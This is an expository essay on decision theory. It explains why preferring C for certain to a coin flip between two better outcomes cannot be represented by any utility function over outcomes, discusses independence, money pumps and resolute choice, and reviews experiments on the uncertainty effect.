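# Preferences over lotteries that no utility function over the outcomes can represent

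## Outcomes, lotteries and what a utility function is

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices relate to one another, especially when the agent does not know what its choice will lead to. In the standard account, expected utility theory, each possible result has a number called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Economists have used the theory to explain the demand for insurance, among much else, and many philosophers regard it as at least part of what it means to choose rationally.

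Someone may prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer getting C for certain to a coin toss between A and B. These preferences are definite, but no utility function over A, B and C can represent them. We need a few definitions to explain why, and to determine whether the problem lies in the preferences or in details of the outcomes that the labels A, B and C omit.

### Lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a possible final result. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation faces a lottery over recovery, disability and death. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1.

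In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller choosing among three holiday destinations likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. A lottery can be written as three probabilities in that order, so (1/2, 0, 1/2) is a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and (0, 1, 0) is Bangkok for certain. If a second fair coin settles which of these two lotteries the traveller gets, the overall chances are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). This new lottery is a mixture of the first two. In general, for lotteries p and q and a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q gives each outcome x the probability λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

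The notation here reduces two draws in a row to one lottery, which assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities. A traveller who hates waiting through two draws would see a difference that the notation cannot express.

A preference ordering ranks lotteries, including those that give one outcome for certain. For any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The ordering contains much more information than a ranking of three cities, which doesn't settle whether the agent prefers Bangkok for certain to the coin flip between the other two.

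### Two functions with one name

People use "utility function" for two different things, and much confusion about unrepresentable preferences comes from running them together.

One kind of utility function V assigns a number V(p) to each whole lottery p. The only condition is that V(p) is at least V(q) exactly when the agent likes p at least as much as q. Only the order of the numbers matters, so cubing them all gives a function that ranks the lotteries the same way.

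The other is a function u over outcomes. Here only the outcomes have numbers of their own, and a lottery gets its place in the ranking from the probability-weighted average

EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For the traveller, three numbers have to fix the ranking of infinitely many lotteries.

V can depend on any feature of a lottery, such as its spread, its worst prize or whether its outcome is certain. An investor might, for example, score each portfolio by its average return minus some multiple of the variance. That score is a valid V, but once three or more different returns are possible, there is no u whose average ranks all the portfolios the same way.

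Numbering the outcomes in the right order and averaging the numbers is also not enough to rank lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two outcomes have the values 2 and 4, and two others have the values 0 and 5. A coin flip between the first two averages 3 and ranks higher than a coin flip between the second two, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second coin flip now averages 5 and ranks higher. So u must also represent the distances between outcomes, and that information has to come from something other than their order.

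For a V to exist, it is enough that there are finitely many outcomes and that the ordering over lotteries is complete (the agent can compare any two), transitive (if p is at least as good as q and q as r, then p is at least as good as r) and continuous (a strict preference survives any small enough change in the probabilities). The economist Gerard Debreu proved much more general results of this kind in the 1950s, but the finite case has a short proof. Some lottery b is at least as good as every other, and some lottery w is at least as bad. Let V(p) be the smallest share of b that makes a mixture of b and w at least as good as p. By continuity, the mixture with that share is exactly as good as p. If the agent prefers p to q, every mixture at least as good as p is also at least as good as q, so V(q) is no larger than V(p). The two can't be equal, because the same mixture would then be exactly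 as good as both p and q. So V(p) is larger than V(q).

The harder question is when such an ordering has a u.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this question in their 1944 book on game theory. The modern form of their answer rests on four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
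- Transitivity: if the agent likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good to it as q. (This follows from the stronger continuity above.)
- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, then for any lottery r and any λ strictly between 0 and 1 it prefers λp + (1 − λ)r to λq + (1 − λ)r.

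The first three have their critics. It is far from obvious that everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence, known as the money pump. An agent that prefers A to C, but will also swap A for B and B for C, will then pay to swap C back for A, and so ends up with A again and less money. Against continuity, many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

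By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u over outcomes whose probability-weighted averages rank all lotteries as the agent does.

One direction is easy to prove. If such a u exists, the averages are numbers, so any two can be compared and their order is transitive. They also change smoothly with the probabilities. Independence holds because the average for λp + (1 − λ)r is λ·EU(p) + (1 − λ)·EU(r). Subtracting the matching expression for q cancels the r terms and leaves λ(EU(p) − EU(q)), which has the same sign as EU(p) − EU(q). So if an agent's preferences violate independence even once, no u represents them.

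The other direction constructs u from the preferences. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, by continuity, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

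In the earlier mixture, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), we can replace Bangkok with its equivalent gamble. By independence, the traveller is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery has only Cardiff and Amsterdam as outcomes, and its chance of Cardiff is 1/4 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 5/8, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same replacement reduces every lottery to a chance of Cardiff, the best outcome, and otherwise Amsterdam. By independence again, the traveller prefers a larger chance of Cardiff. So this traveller prefers Bangkok for certain, which is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, to the mixture, which is equivalent to a 5/8 chance.

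The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam got 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every utility function for the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a is positive, just as two temperature scales can differ in their zero and the size of their degree. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the ratios of differences in utility are the same for all of these functions. We can therefore say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

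Any transformation of V that keeps the order represents the same preferences, so a V that is not an average of utilities does not show that u doesn't exist. For example, if an agent has a u, raising e to the power of each lottery's expected utility still ranks the lotteries correctly, but the result is not the average of any numbers assigned to the outcomes. To show that an ordering has no u, one must find preferences that are inconsistent with every possible assignment of numbers to outcomes.

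How much it matters that no u exists depends on what one takes utility to be. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think utility measures something in the agent, such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who think it is only a convenient way to write preferences down. A realist can say that an agent who breaks the axioms has utilities but fails to maximise their average, whereas for a constructivist such an agent has no utilities.

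### The axiom that does the work

Any ordering that satisfies the first three axioms in their stronger form has a V. It has a u if and only if it also satisfies independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book never stated the independence condition, but Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* how the book assumed it implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, rather than single lotteries. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is, which is the indifference version of independence. Adding masses relies on a similar condition, that replacing an object on the scale with another of equal mass doesn't change the total. The condition for mass is an undisputed experimental fact, but the one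 for preferences is not.

The book's explicit conditions were weaker than independence. Two of them together amount to betweenness, the condition that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks between the two. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that betweenness was enough for expected utility, and Savage accepted that full independence was needed only after corresponding with Paul Samuelson in 1950. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the independence axiom that same year, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained where the book had implicitly assumed it.

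Samuelson hesitated over independence but came to accept it because the branches of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, because the two are useful together. But an agent who faces a mixture of p and r never gets both, so, he reasoned, r should not affect how p compares with q.

The argument is good, but it overlooks that a prize the agent never receives can still affect the agent, who may have hoped or prepared for it. Whether such effects make the agent's preferences violate independence depends on whether the outcomes include them.

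### Ordinary risk aversion fits

Caution about gambles does not break the axiom. Let A be $100, B $40 and C nothing, and suppose someone takes the $40 over a coin flip between the other two, although the flip pays $50 on average. All this requires is

u(B) > ½·u(A) + ½·u(C).

The square root of the amount of money can serve as a utility function for someone who prefers the $40, since it assigns about 6.3 to the $40 and an average of 5 to the coin flip. For a gambler who prefers the coin flip, u(B) is below the average utility of the two prizes. A utility function can represent either preference because B ranks between the two prizes, so its utility can lie anywhere between theirs.

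The idea is older than the axioms. In the eighteenth century Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which a coin is thrown until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail, so the average prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Thoma recounts that Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that people should maximise average utility instead of average money, since an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. This makes u a curved function of money, which expected utility theory allows. A curve in u can't explain the three-outcome pattern, because there the certain outcome is worse than both prizes.

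### Saying more about an outcome

"Amsterdam" is an incomplete description of a holiday, because the traveller may feel differently about Amsterdam as a gift and Amsterdam after losing a coin flip for Cardiff. Enriching an outcome means describing it together with a further fact of this kind, such as the odds it came from, someone's forecast of it or the feeling it causes. Each version then has its own utility, and the lotteries are over this longer list of outcomes. Savage wanted outcomes to cover everything that might happen to the person. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James M. Joyce, under which a description is too short if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it. She also records the worry that the axioms no longer rule out much if the descriptions are fine enough.

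The pleasure or dread of gambling is the oldest candidate for such an addition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw the problem and wrote that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level". Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, reads them as making very clear that their theory disregards any utility or disutility in the act of gambling. Utilities attached only to Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam cannot include it.

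One can put the utility of gambling into V, as Fishburn does in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* with an extra term that applies when the agent compares a gamble with a sure thing. But Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) show in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* that a utility of gambling almost unavoidably violates either transitivity or the principle that better prizes make a better lottery. They suspect that von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen such a conflict. One can instead put the utility of gambling into the outcomes, so that Amsterdam won in a draw and Amsterdam received as a gift become two outcomes with two utilities.

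## The three-outcome case and the proof that no utility function fits it

An agent has the three-outcome pattern if it prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers C for certain to a coin flip that pays A on heads and B on tails. Suppose that some utility function u over the outcomes represents these preferences. The expected utility of a certain outcome is just the utility of that outcome, so the first two preferences require

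u(A) > u(B) > u(C).

The expected utility of the flip is ½·u(A) + ½·u(B). Both utilities in this average are greater than u(C), so the average is too:

½·u(A) + ½·u(B) > u(C).

An agent with this utility function would therefore prefer the flip to C. Our agent prefers C to the flip, so u doesn't represent its preferences. The argument uses only the order of u's three values, which every candidate must share, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

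If A, B and C have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the flip has an expected utility of 2.5, but to match the agent's preferences it would have to be less than 1. Moving the utilities closer together, to 1.02, 1.01 and 1, gives the flip an expected utility of 1.015, which is still more than C's. Biasing the coin doesn't help either. If A has probability p, the expected utility with the original numbers is 2 + p, which is always more than 1.

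A single coin flip is enough to rule out a utility function in the three-outcome pattern, whereas the better-known Allais preferences require two choices among four lotteries.

### The clash with independence

We can reach the same contradiction from the axioms, without mentioning u. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. We then apply independence twice.

1. Mix A and C each half and half with B. Since the agent prefers A to C, it must prefer half A and half B to half C and half B.
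2. Mix B and C each half and half with C. Since the agent prefers B to C, it must prefer half B and half C to half C and half C, which is just C for certain.

By transitivity, the agent must prefer the flip between A and B to C. In the running example, the three lotteries come to 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

An agent whose preferences are transitive and fit the pattern must reject at least one of these steps. If it rejects the second, it won't give up C for a gamble between C and something better, perhaps because it dislikes any gambling. Rejecting only the first is odder. The agent will then give up C for a gamble between B and C, but if the C in that gamble is replaced with A, the best outcome, the agent prefers getting C for certain.

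The pattern violates even a very weak version of independence. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) discusses a version that rules out only complete reversals, in which an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture containing Y to the same mixture with X in its place. Our agent ranks B above C and C above the flip, so it ranks B above the flip. B for certain is the same lottery as half B and half B, so the agent prefers half B and half B to half A and half B, even though it prefers A to B. Gustafsson points out that Allais preferences do not by themselves violate this version.

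### Theories without independence

Since the 1980s economists and philosophers have proposed several theories that drop independence, largely to allow Allais preferences. The best-known ones still rule out the three-outcome pattern, because it also violates two weaker conditions. Betweenness requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, but the agent ranks the flip below both A and B. Dominance requires the agent to prefer a lottery to C if every possible outcome of the lottery is better than C. Both outcomes of the flip are better than C, but the agent does not prefer the flip to C.

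Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, sets out two theories that keep betweenness. In weighted utility, due to Chew, each outcome has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

V(p) = Σ u(x)·w(x)·p(x) / Σ w(x)·p(x).

If B has nine times the weight of A, the flip between them is worth (3 + 9·2)/(1 + 9) = 2.1. Putting more weight on B brings the value closer to 2, but the value stays above 2 for any positive weights, so it can't fall below 1.

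In Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, an outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and a number β greater than −1 controls how much disappointments count relative to pleasant surprises. The value v of the flip appears on both sides of the equation that defines it:

v = ½·2 + ½·(3 + βv)/(1 + β).

The solution is v = 2 + 1/(2 + β), which is the ordinary 2.5 when β = 0 and 2.1 when β = 8. However strongly the agent dislikes disappointment, the flip is worth more than 2.

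In rank-dependent utility, by contrast, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes, so a cautious agent can give extra weight to the worst one. The weights still add up to 1. If the better prize in the flip gets weight ¼ and the worse one ¾, the flip is worth 2.25.

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a version of this approach as an account of rational choice. On her theory, the value of a two-outcome gamble is its worse utility plus the possible gain over it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the gain and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. For the flip this is

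2 + r(½)·(3 − 2).

With r(p) = p², the flip is again worth 2.25. Since r(½) lies between 0 and 1, the flip is worth at least 2 whatever r the agent has. The extreme case is maximin, where the agent judges each gamble only by its worst outcome. In Buchak's theory, this corresponds to an r that is 0 for every probability below 1. Even then the flip is worth 2, the same as B and more than C.

These results don't depend on the numbers 3, 2 and 1. In each theory, the value of the flip is some average of u(A) and u(B), so it can't be lower than u(B).

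Buchak's reasons for allowing caution don't justify the agent's preference either. She argues that people may reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the least it can yield. Someone who values every dollar equally can still take $50 over a coin flip between nothing and $100, because the $50 is guaranteed. But the flip between A and B guarantees at least B, which is better than C, so an agent that cares about guarantees should take the flip.

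### A ranking with the pattern

It would be wrong to conclude that the preferences are incoherent in the sense of going round in a circle. Suppose the agent computes the expected utility of each lottery with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and subtracts a fixed charge of 2 if there is any uncertainty about the outcome. Then

V(A) = 3, V(B) = 2, V(C) = 1 and V(flip) = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

This rule gives every other lottery a number too, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The agent will swap the flip for C, C for B and B for A, and then stop, so no series of swaps among these four options will return it to one it gave up.

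The fixed charge has to be more than 1.5 to push the flip below C. With a charge of 2, a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise B has the value p, so the agent prefers C even to a 999 in 1,000 chance of A with B otherwise.

The agent also violates continuity, because it prefers B for certain to every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales (2023) shows in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that such an agent will give up the same fixed amount to remove a risk no matter how small the risk is. Our agent would give up almost 2 units of utility to remove a one-in-a-million chance of C. Bales doesn't count this as exploitation, since the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. He finds no true exploitation argument for continuity in the literature, although there are such arguments for the other three axioms.

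A rule without this jump at certainty can produce the same pattern. One example is the investor's score from earlier, average return minus a multiple of the variance, applied to utility instead of return. The flip has an average utility of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the agent subtracts eight times the variance, the flip is again worth 0.5, while A, B and C keep their values because their variance is zero.

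Under this rule, the penalty shrinks as a gamble gets closer to certainty. A gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of A, and otherwise B, is worth about 2.99. The agent prefers C to a gamble between A and B only if the chance of A is between roughly 18% and 70%. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so it violates only one of the four axioms, independence.

### Paying two fees

Are such preferences irrational? *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Arbital's online introduction to expected utility, gives an example in which someone values an orange as much as two apples and a plum as much as half an apple. They can trade one apple for a coin flip that gives them either an orange or three plums. They value either prize more than the apple, so refusing the trade is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

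An agent with the three-outcome pattern would turn it down. But pointing this out only repeats that the agent ranks the flip below C. To persuade someone who doesn't already accept dominance, a critic would want to show that the agent ends up worse off by its own standards.

The usual way to do this is to offer the agent a series of trades. Suppose it starts with the flip, its value function is the one with the fixed charge of 2, and each trade has a fee worth 0.1.

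Before the toss, a trader offers to swap the flip for C, for a fee. The flip is worth 0.5 to the agent and C is worth 0.9 after the fee, so the agent pays. Once everyone has seen how the coin landed, the trader offers to swap C for the outcome the coin selected, for a second fee. After both fees, that outcome is worth 2.8 if the coin landed heads and the agent gets A, or 1.8 if it landed tails and the agent gets B. Either is better than the 0.9 the agent has, so it pays again.

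The agent ends up with the result of the flip minus two fees, and it could have had the same result without the fees by refusing both trades. The trader must show the coin before making the second offer, because until the agent knows which prize it would get, the penalty for uncertainty still applies and the agent would rather keep C.

Arbital uses a similar argument against Allais preferences, in which someone pays a penny to throw a switch before a coin toss and another penny to throw it back afterwards. The person pays the second penny only if the coin lands tails, because on heads they get nothing and the switch no longer matters. The agent with the flip, however, pays its second fee on either result.

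### An agent that looks ahead

The agent in this story treats each trade as if it were the last. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this a myopic approach and contrasts it with a sophisticated one, in which the agent accounts now for what it will do later. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects on the same grounds to the simple argument against circular preferences, because an agent that looked at all the coming trades wouldn't start on them.

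For the agent with the flip there are three plans to compare.

| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flip | A | B | 0.5 |
| Swap for C and keep it | C minus one fee | C minus one fee | 0.9 |
| Swap for C, then swap back | A minus two fees | B minus two fees | 0.3 |

A sophisticated agent knows that after the toss it will want to swap back. It therefore can't carry out the second plan, and accepting the first trade would leave it with the third. It compares 0.3 with 0.5, keeps the flip and pays nothing.

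That stops the trader, but the agent ends up with the flip even though it prefers C and is being offered C. The obstacle is the agent's own later choice, so the agent would pay to have that choice removed. Gustafsson describes a sequence of trades that exploits this willingness to pay and requires only that the agent prefer A to B and B to the flip.

Suppose the agent owns B and is offered a free exchange of B for A if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent keeps B. Before the toss, the agent can pay 0.1 to cancel the offer. If it doesn't cancel, it knows it will take A on heads, so it has a coin flip between A and B, worth 0.5. If it cancels, it has B less the fee, worth 1.9. The agent therefore pays to cancel the offer, even though it prefers A to B.

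Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with B minus the fee. It could have kept B for free by turning down A on heads. Foresight doesn't protect the agent this time, since it pays because it predicts its later choice.

Gustafsson also gives a version without payments, which relies on two principles. First, a rational agent never follows a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan open to it, and this holds at every point the agent might reach, including after the toss. Second, rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. In the example with the free exchange, before the toss the agent prefers the plan of keeping B, worth 2, to the plan of taking A on heads, worth 0.5. If the coin lands heads, it then prefers A to B. Whichever plan it follows, it prefers the other at some point.

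One can accept all this and still doubt that it proves irrationality. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a series of trades that exploits circular preferences even if the agent looks ahead, because the would-be exploiter persists. It then questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality. An agent that never meets such a trader loses no money this way, so the doubt is reasonable if the charge of irrationality rests on lost money. Gustafsson's version avoids this doubt because it involves no payments and the agent is in conflict only with itself.

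### An agent that keeps to its plan

An agent could instead choose the best plan at the start and then carry it out, even if it later prefers something else. Philosophers call this resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists it, along with foresight, among the influential objections that often lead people to dismiss arguments of this kind.

A resolute agent that starts with the flip picks the second plan in the table. It pays one fee for C, which it preferred to the flip, and refuses to swap back. A resolute agent that owns B pays nothing to cancel the free exchange, because it decides to keep B and sticks to that decision.

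This avoids every loss described so far, but when the coin shows heads and the uncertainty is over, the agent has to turn down A, even though A costs nothing and the agent still prefers it to B. That preference is part of the pattern. Anyone who saw only this last choice would conclude that the agent prefers B to A.

A defender of resolute choice can answer that the agent's preferences were about whole lotteries. Before the toss, the agent wanted B for certain, and it could get that only by refusing A on heads. Gustafsson's first principle requires the agent to judge its plans afresh after the toss, but a resolute agent denies that it must. The two sides disagree about whether a risk the agent no longer faces can still be a reason for its choice. If the agent cares only about A, B and C, it is hard to see how such a risk could be a reason, since refusing A once the coin has landed heads gets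 the agent nothing it wants.

### Whether B after a draw is still B

The two-fee argument also assumes that the prize the agent buys back is the same outcome as the prize it would have had by keeping the flip. The standard theory similarly assumes that only outcomes and their probabilities matter, an axiom that the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls "no fun in gambling".

The argument may fail if the agent's charge of 2 stands for something that happens to the agent. How it would fail depends on what the charge is for.

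Perhaps the agent values a prize less if it came from a draw. Then A from a draw has utility 1 and B from a draw has utility 0. Their average is 0.5, so ordinary expected utility now ranks the flip below C. The agent pays the first fee to get C, which it prefers to the flip. It then has no reason to pay the second fee, so it keeps C. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers it a drawn A, worth 0.8 after both fees, but it already has 0.9. If the coin lands tails, the offer is even worse.

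Or perhaps the agent dislikes waiting while its prize is uncertain. If it swaps the flip for C and doesn't expect the second offer, it has nothing to wait for. It then buys A or B after the toss and ends up with 2.8 or 1.8. If it had kept the flip, it would have won the same prize, but the unpleasant wait would have reduced the outcome's value to 1 or 0. The agent has paid 0.2 in fees to avoid a loss of 2, so it is better off by 1.8.

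Arbital argues against replies of this sort in defense of Allais preferences. It accepts that certainty can be valuable for planning, but argues that this value should grow smoothly with confidence, with no jump at 100%. Its example also leaves only a minute before the toss, which is too short to plan anything. It accepts that people may value the feeling of certainty too, but doubts that a minute of that feeling should outweigh a chance at millions of dollars.

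The same doubt applies to the three-outcome pattern. The penalty for uncertainty must be more than 1.5, and the difference between A and C is 2, so the uncertainty must be more than three quarters as bad for the agent as getting C instead of A. That is plausible if the prizes are small or the uncertainty harms the agent a lot, but much less plausible if the prizes are important and the coin lands a minute later.

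If the agent insists that nothing of this kind is going on, and that it cares only about which of A, B and C it gets, we can still criticise its preference for C over the flip without any trades, because the flip gives it A instead of C on heads and B instead of C on tails. Gustafsson argues that even a risk-averse agent should accept dominance in such a case, and notes that Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger form of dominance. He adds that in every compelling violation of independence, each preference on its own respects dominance, whereas here the preference for C over the flip violates it.

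## People who value a gamble below its worst prize

Economists have found people pricing gambles as though they rejected dominance, which seems like a principle nobody would break on purpose. In *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006), Gneezy, List and Wu asked some people what they would pay for a $50 gift certificate from the bookseller Barnes & Noble. They asked other people what they would pay for a lottery ticket with an even chance of a $50 or a $100 certificate. *When Risk is Weird* (Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2016) reports average prices of $26.10 for the certificate and $16.12 for the ticket, even though the ticket's worst prize was the same $50 certificate.

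More than 1,000 people took part in the experiments, which included real and imaginary purchases and field experiments. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009) note in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* that the effect also appeared with payments due in a year, sports cards and work effort. When people priced imaginary certificates, the effect appeared at even odds and at 60 to 40 in either direction, but not at more lopsided odds.

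Gneezy and colleagues suggested that people who see only the ticket start from its average face value, $75, and subtract something for the risk, instead of valuing the two prizes separately. This would make them much like the investor who subtracts a multiple of the variance. Since they never price the $50 certificate, they may not notice that they have valued the ticket below it.

### Adding a third outcome

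Let A be the $100 certificate, B the $50 certificate and C a $20 bill. Suppose the most one person would pay is the average in each case, $26.10 for B and $16.12 for the ticket. This person would rather have B than keep the $20, but would rather keep the $20 than have the ticket. If they also prefer A to B, they have the three-outcome pattern.

Any sum between $16.12 and $26.10 could serve as C. In general, if an agent prefers B for certain to a flip between B and something better, and there are outcomes at every level of value between B and the flip, one of them can serve as C. No utility function puts the flip below B, so none fits even without C. But C makes the preference easier to see as odd, since this person would pay $20 for the $50 certificate but not for a ticket that guarantees at least that certificate.

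### Two groups and one person

Nobody in that comparison priced both the certificate and the ticket, so it doesn't identify anyone with these preferences. But if everyone valued the ticket at least as highly as the certificate, two randomly chosen groups could produce a lower average price for the ticket only by luck. So if each person has a fixed price for each item, some people must value the ticket less. They might be a small minority with a strong dislike of lottery tickets.

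One can estimate the minimum share of people who value a gamble below its worst prize by comparing all the prices instead of the averages. Suppose 70% of the people who see the ticket offer less than $25 for it, while only 20% of those who see the certificate offer less than $25. If the groups are alike, at least 50% of people would offer less than $25 for the ticket but $25 or more for the certificate. In *Direct Risk Aversion* (2009), Uri Simonsohn reported a minimum of this kind, finding that at least 62% of participants showed the effect. People in his data valued gambles at 65% of the value of the worse prize. He attributed the effect to direct risk aversion, a distaste for uncertainty itself.

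The minimum depends on the assumption that people have fixed prices. Someone might offer $26 for the certificate and $16 for the ticket when they see each one alone, but take the ticket if they could have either for free. This person prefers the certificate to $20, $20 to the ticket, and the ticket to the certificate. Their preferences are cyclic, so they have no V, whereas an agent with the three-outcome pattern can have one. Prices from separate groups don't distinguish between the two cases.

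Matthew Leitch predicted that many people would notice the inconsistency and correct it if they were asked to value both the gamble and its worst prize. He was commenting as a reader on *Valuing risky prospects below their worst outcome* (2009), a blog summary of Simonsohn's work. Doron Sonsino had already run an experiment in which the same people valued both, which Rydval and colleagues describe. Participants bid in online auctions for three certificates, including one for a luxury weekend and one for a gourmet dinner. They then bid for gambles between pairs of these certificates while looking at their earlier bids.

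In Sonsino's auction experiment, participants bid less for a gamble than for either of its prizes in almost 12% of cases, and 27% of them did so at least once. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these bids, since careless bids should sometimes be too high as well, and participants bid more for a gamble than for its better prize in only 0.75% of cases. When Sonsino asked participants how they would explain such low bids, they most often chose "aversion to lotteries". Rydval and colleagues suspect that the auction format, the order of the bids and the long description of the draw contributed to the result. Even at face value, the result shows only a minority of participants valuing a gamble below its worst prize.

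### Whether people understood the ticket

Many people may have thought that the ticket could win nothing. Keren and Willemsen repeated the certificate task in 2009 and then tested whether participants had understood it. According to Rydval and colleagues, only 29–43% passed when the description was purely verbal and close to the original. When a coin flip or a spinner decided the prize, 69–87% passed, and the effect on average prices disappeared. The effect seemed to occur only among people who had failed the test. But Mislavsky and Simonsohn reanalysed the raw data using all the prices instead of the averages, and found that a substantial share of participants showed the effect.

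Simonsohn's own experiments also count against misunderstanding as the explanation. He made the instructions clearer and used pairs of bookstore and restaurant certificates. Participants who weren't offered a gamble priced both certificates in a pair, in case the worse one looked less attractive next to the better one. They still valued the gambles' worse prizes more highly than other participants valued the gambles. In a further experiment, 79% of participants passed Keren and Willemsen's test and 92% passed a multiple-choice version with the same logic. Rydval and colleagues object that he didn't ask these participants to price the worse certificate, so nobody can tell whether the effect occurred among them.

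Rydval and colleagues tried to describe the gamble so that no one could misread it. They first compared two groups of 32 students in Prague. The group that read the original instructions offered an average of 90% of the smaller certificate's face value for the ticket. The other group read that they would get a certificate whose value depended on a fair coin, and offered an average of 111%.

In later sessions, the experimenter put two certificates into a bag, or two table tennis balls that stood for them, and showed how a participant would draw one without looking. One prize was worth twice as much as the other. In a version with real money, the smaller certificate was worth about $10. On average, 53 people offered 84% of that certificate's face value for the draw, while another 53 offered 63% for the certificate. People also offered more for the gamble than for its smaller prize when the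 purchases were imaginary, both for certificates and for payments due in a year.

This is good evidence that the effect is not a general feature of how people value gambles, but weaker evidence that the original participants misunderstood. Rydval and colleagues decline to draw the second conclusion because the language, the certificates and the participants were also different.

Mislavsky and Simonsohn list several teams that replicated the effect, including Andreoni and Sprenger in 2011. In *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, Ahler and Sood (2023) replicated the main finding in two larger and more representative surveys, but found that the effect weakened when a phrase made clear that people were guaranteed at least the worse prize. Misunderstanding therefore seems to account for part of the effect, and the dispute is about how much remains once people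 understand the gamble.

### Labels, buyers and sellers

A lottery ticket and a gift certificate also differ in name. In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept* (2013), Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein asked people how much they would pay for the same gamble under different labels, with a chance that they would actually have to buy it. People offered an average of $5.68 for a "lottery ticket" that would give them either a $10 or a $20 Best Buy gift card, and $9.52 for a "gift card" that would be worth either $10 or $20. These averages include only people who knew that $10 was the least they could get.

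Yang and colleagues recruited 605 people for another experiment to test whether the label could produce the whole effect. Some priced a guaranteed $50 certificate and others priced an even chance of $50 or $100, under one of six labels, so some people priced a "lottery ticket" that was sure to give them a $50 certificate. When both offers had the same label, the minimum share of people showing the effect ranged from about 1% to 16%, depending on the label. It rose to between 34% and 58% when the gamble had a risky-sounding name and the sure prize was called a "gift certificate".

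Ownership also affected the price. When the prizes were $50 and $100, buyers offered $25.60 under the lottery label and $42.64 under the certificate label. People who already owned the gamble wanted about $50 for it under either label. Yang and colleagues explain this by an aversion to bad deals. Buyers worry about paying too much and then getting the smaller prize, so anything that suggests risk lowers their offer. Sellers worry about selling the gamble for less than it is worth, so they consider both prizes.

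This makes it hard to infer an ordering over lotteries from the prices. If people ranked the gamble below $30, those who owned it should have been willing to sell it for $30. A dislike that appears only when people have to pay for the gamble is more likely a reaction to the purchase than to the gamble itself.

The type of question may matter in a similar way. In *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, Moon and Nelson (2015) ran seven studies and found the apparent dislike of risk when people had to name a price, but they question whether people show it on other measures. Mislavsky and Simonsohn note that Moon and Nelson didn't find the effect when people made choices, although Gneezy and colleagues had.

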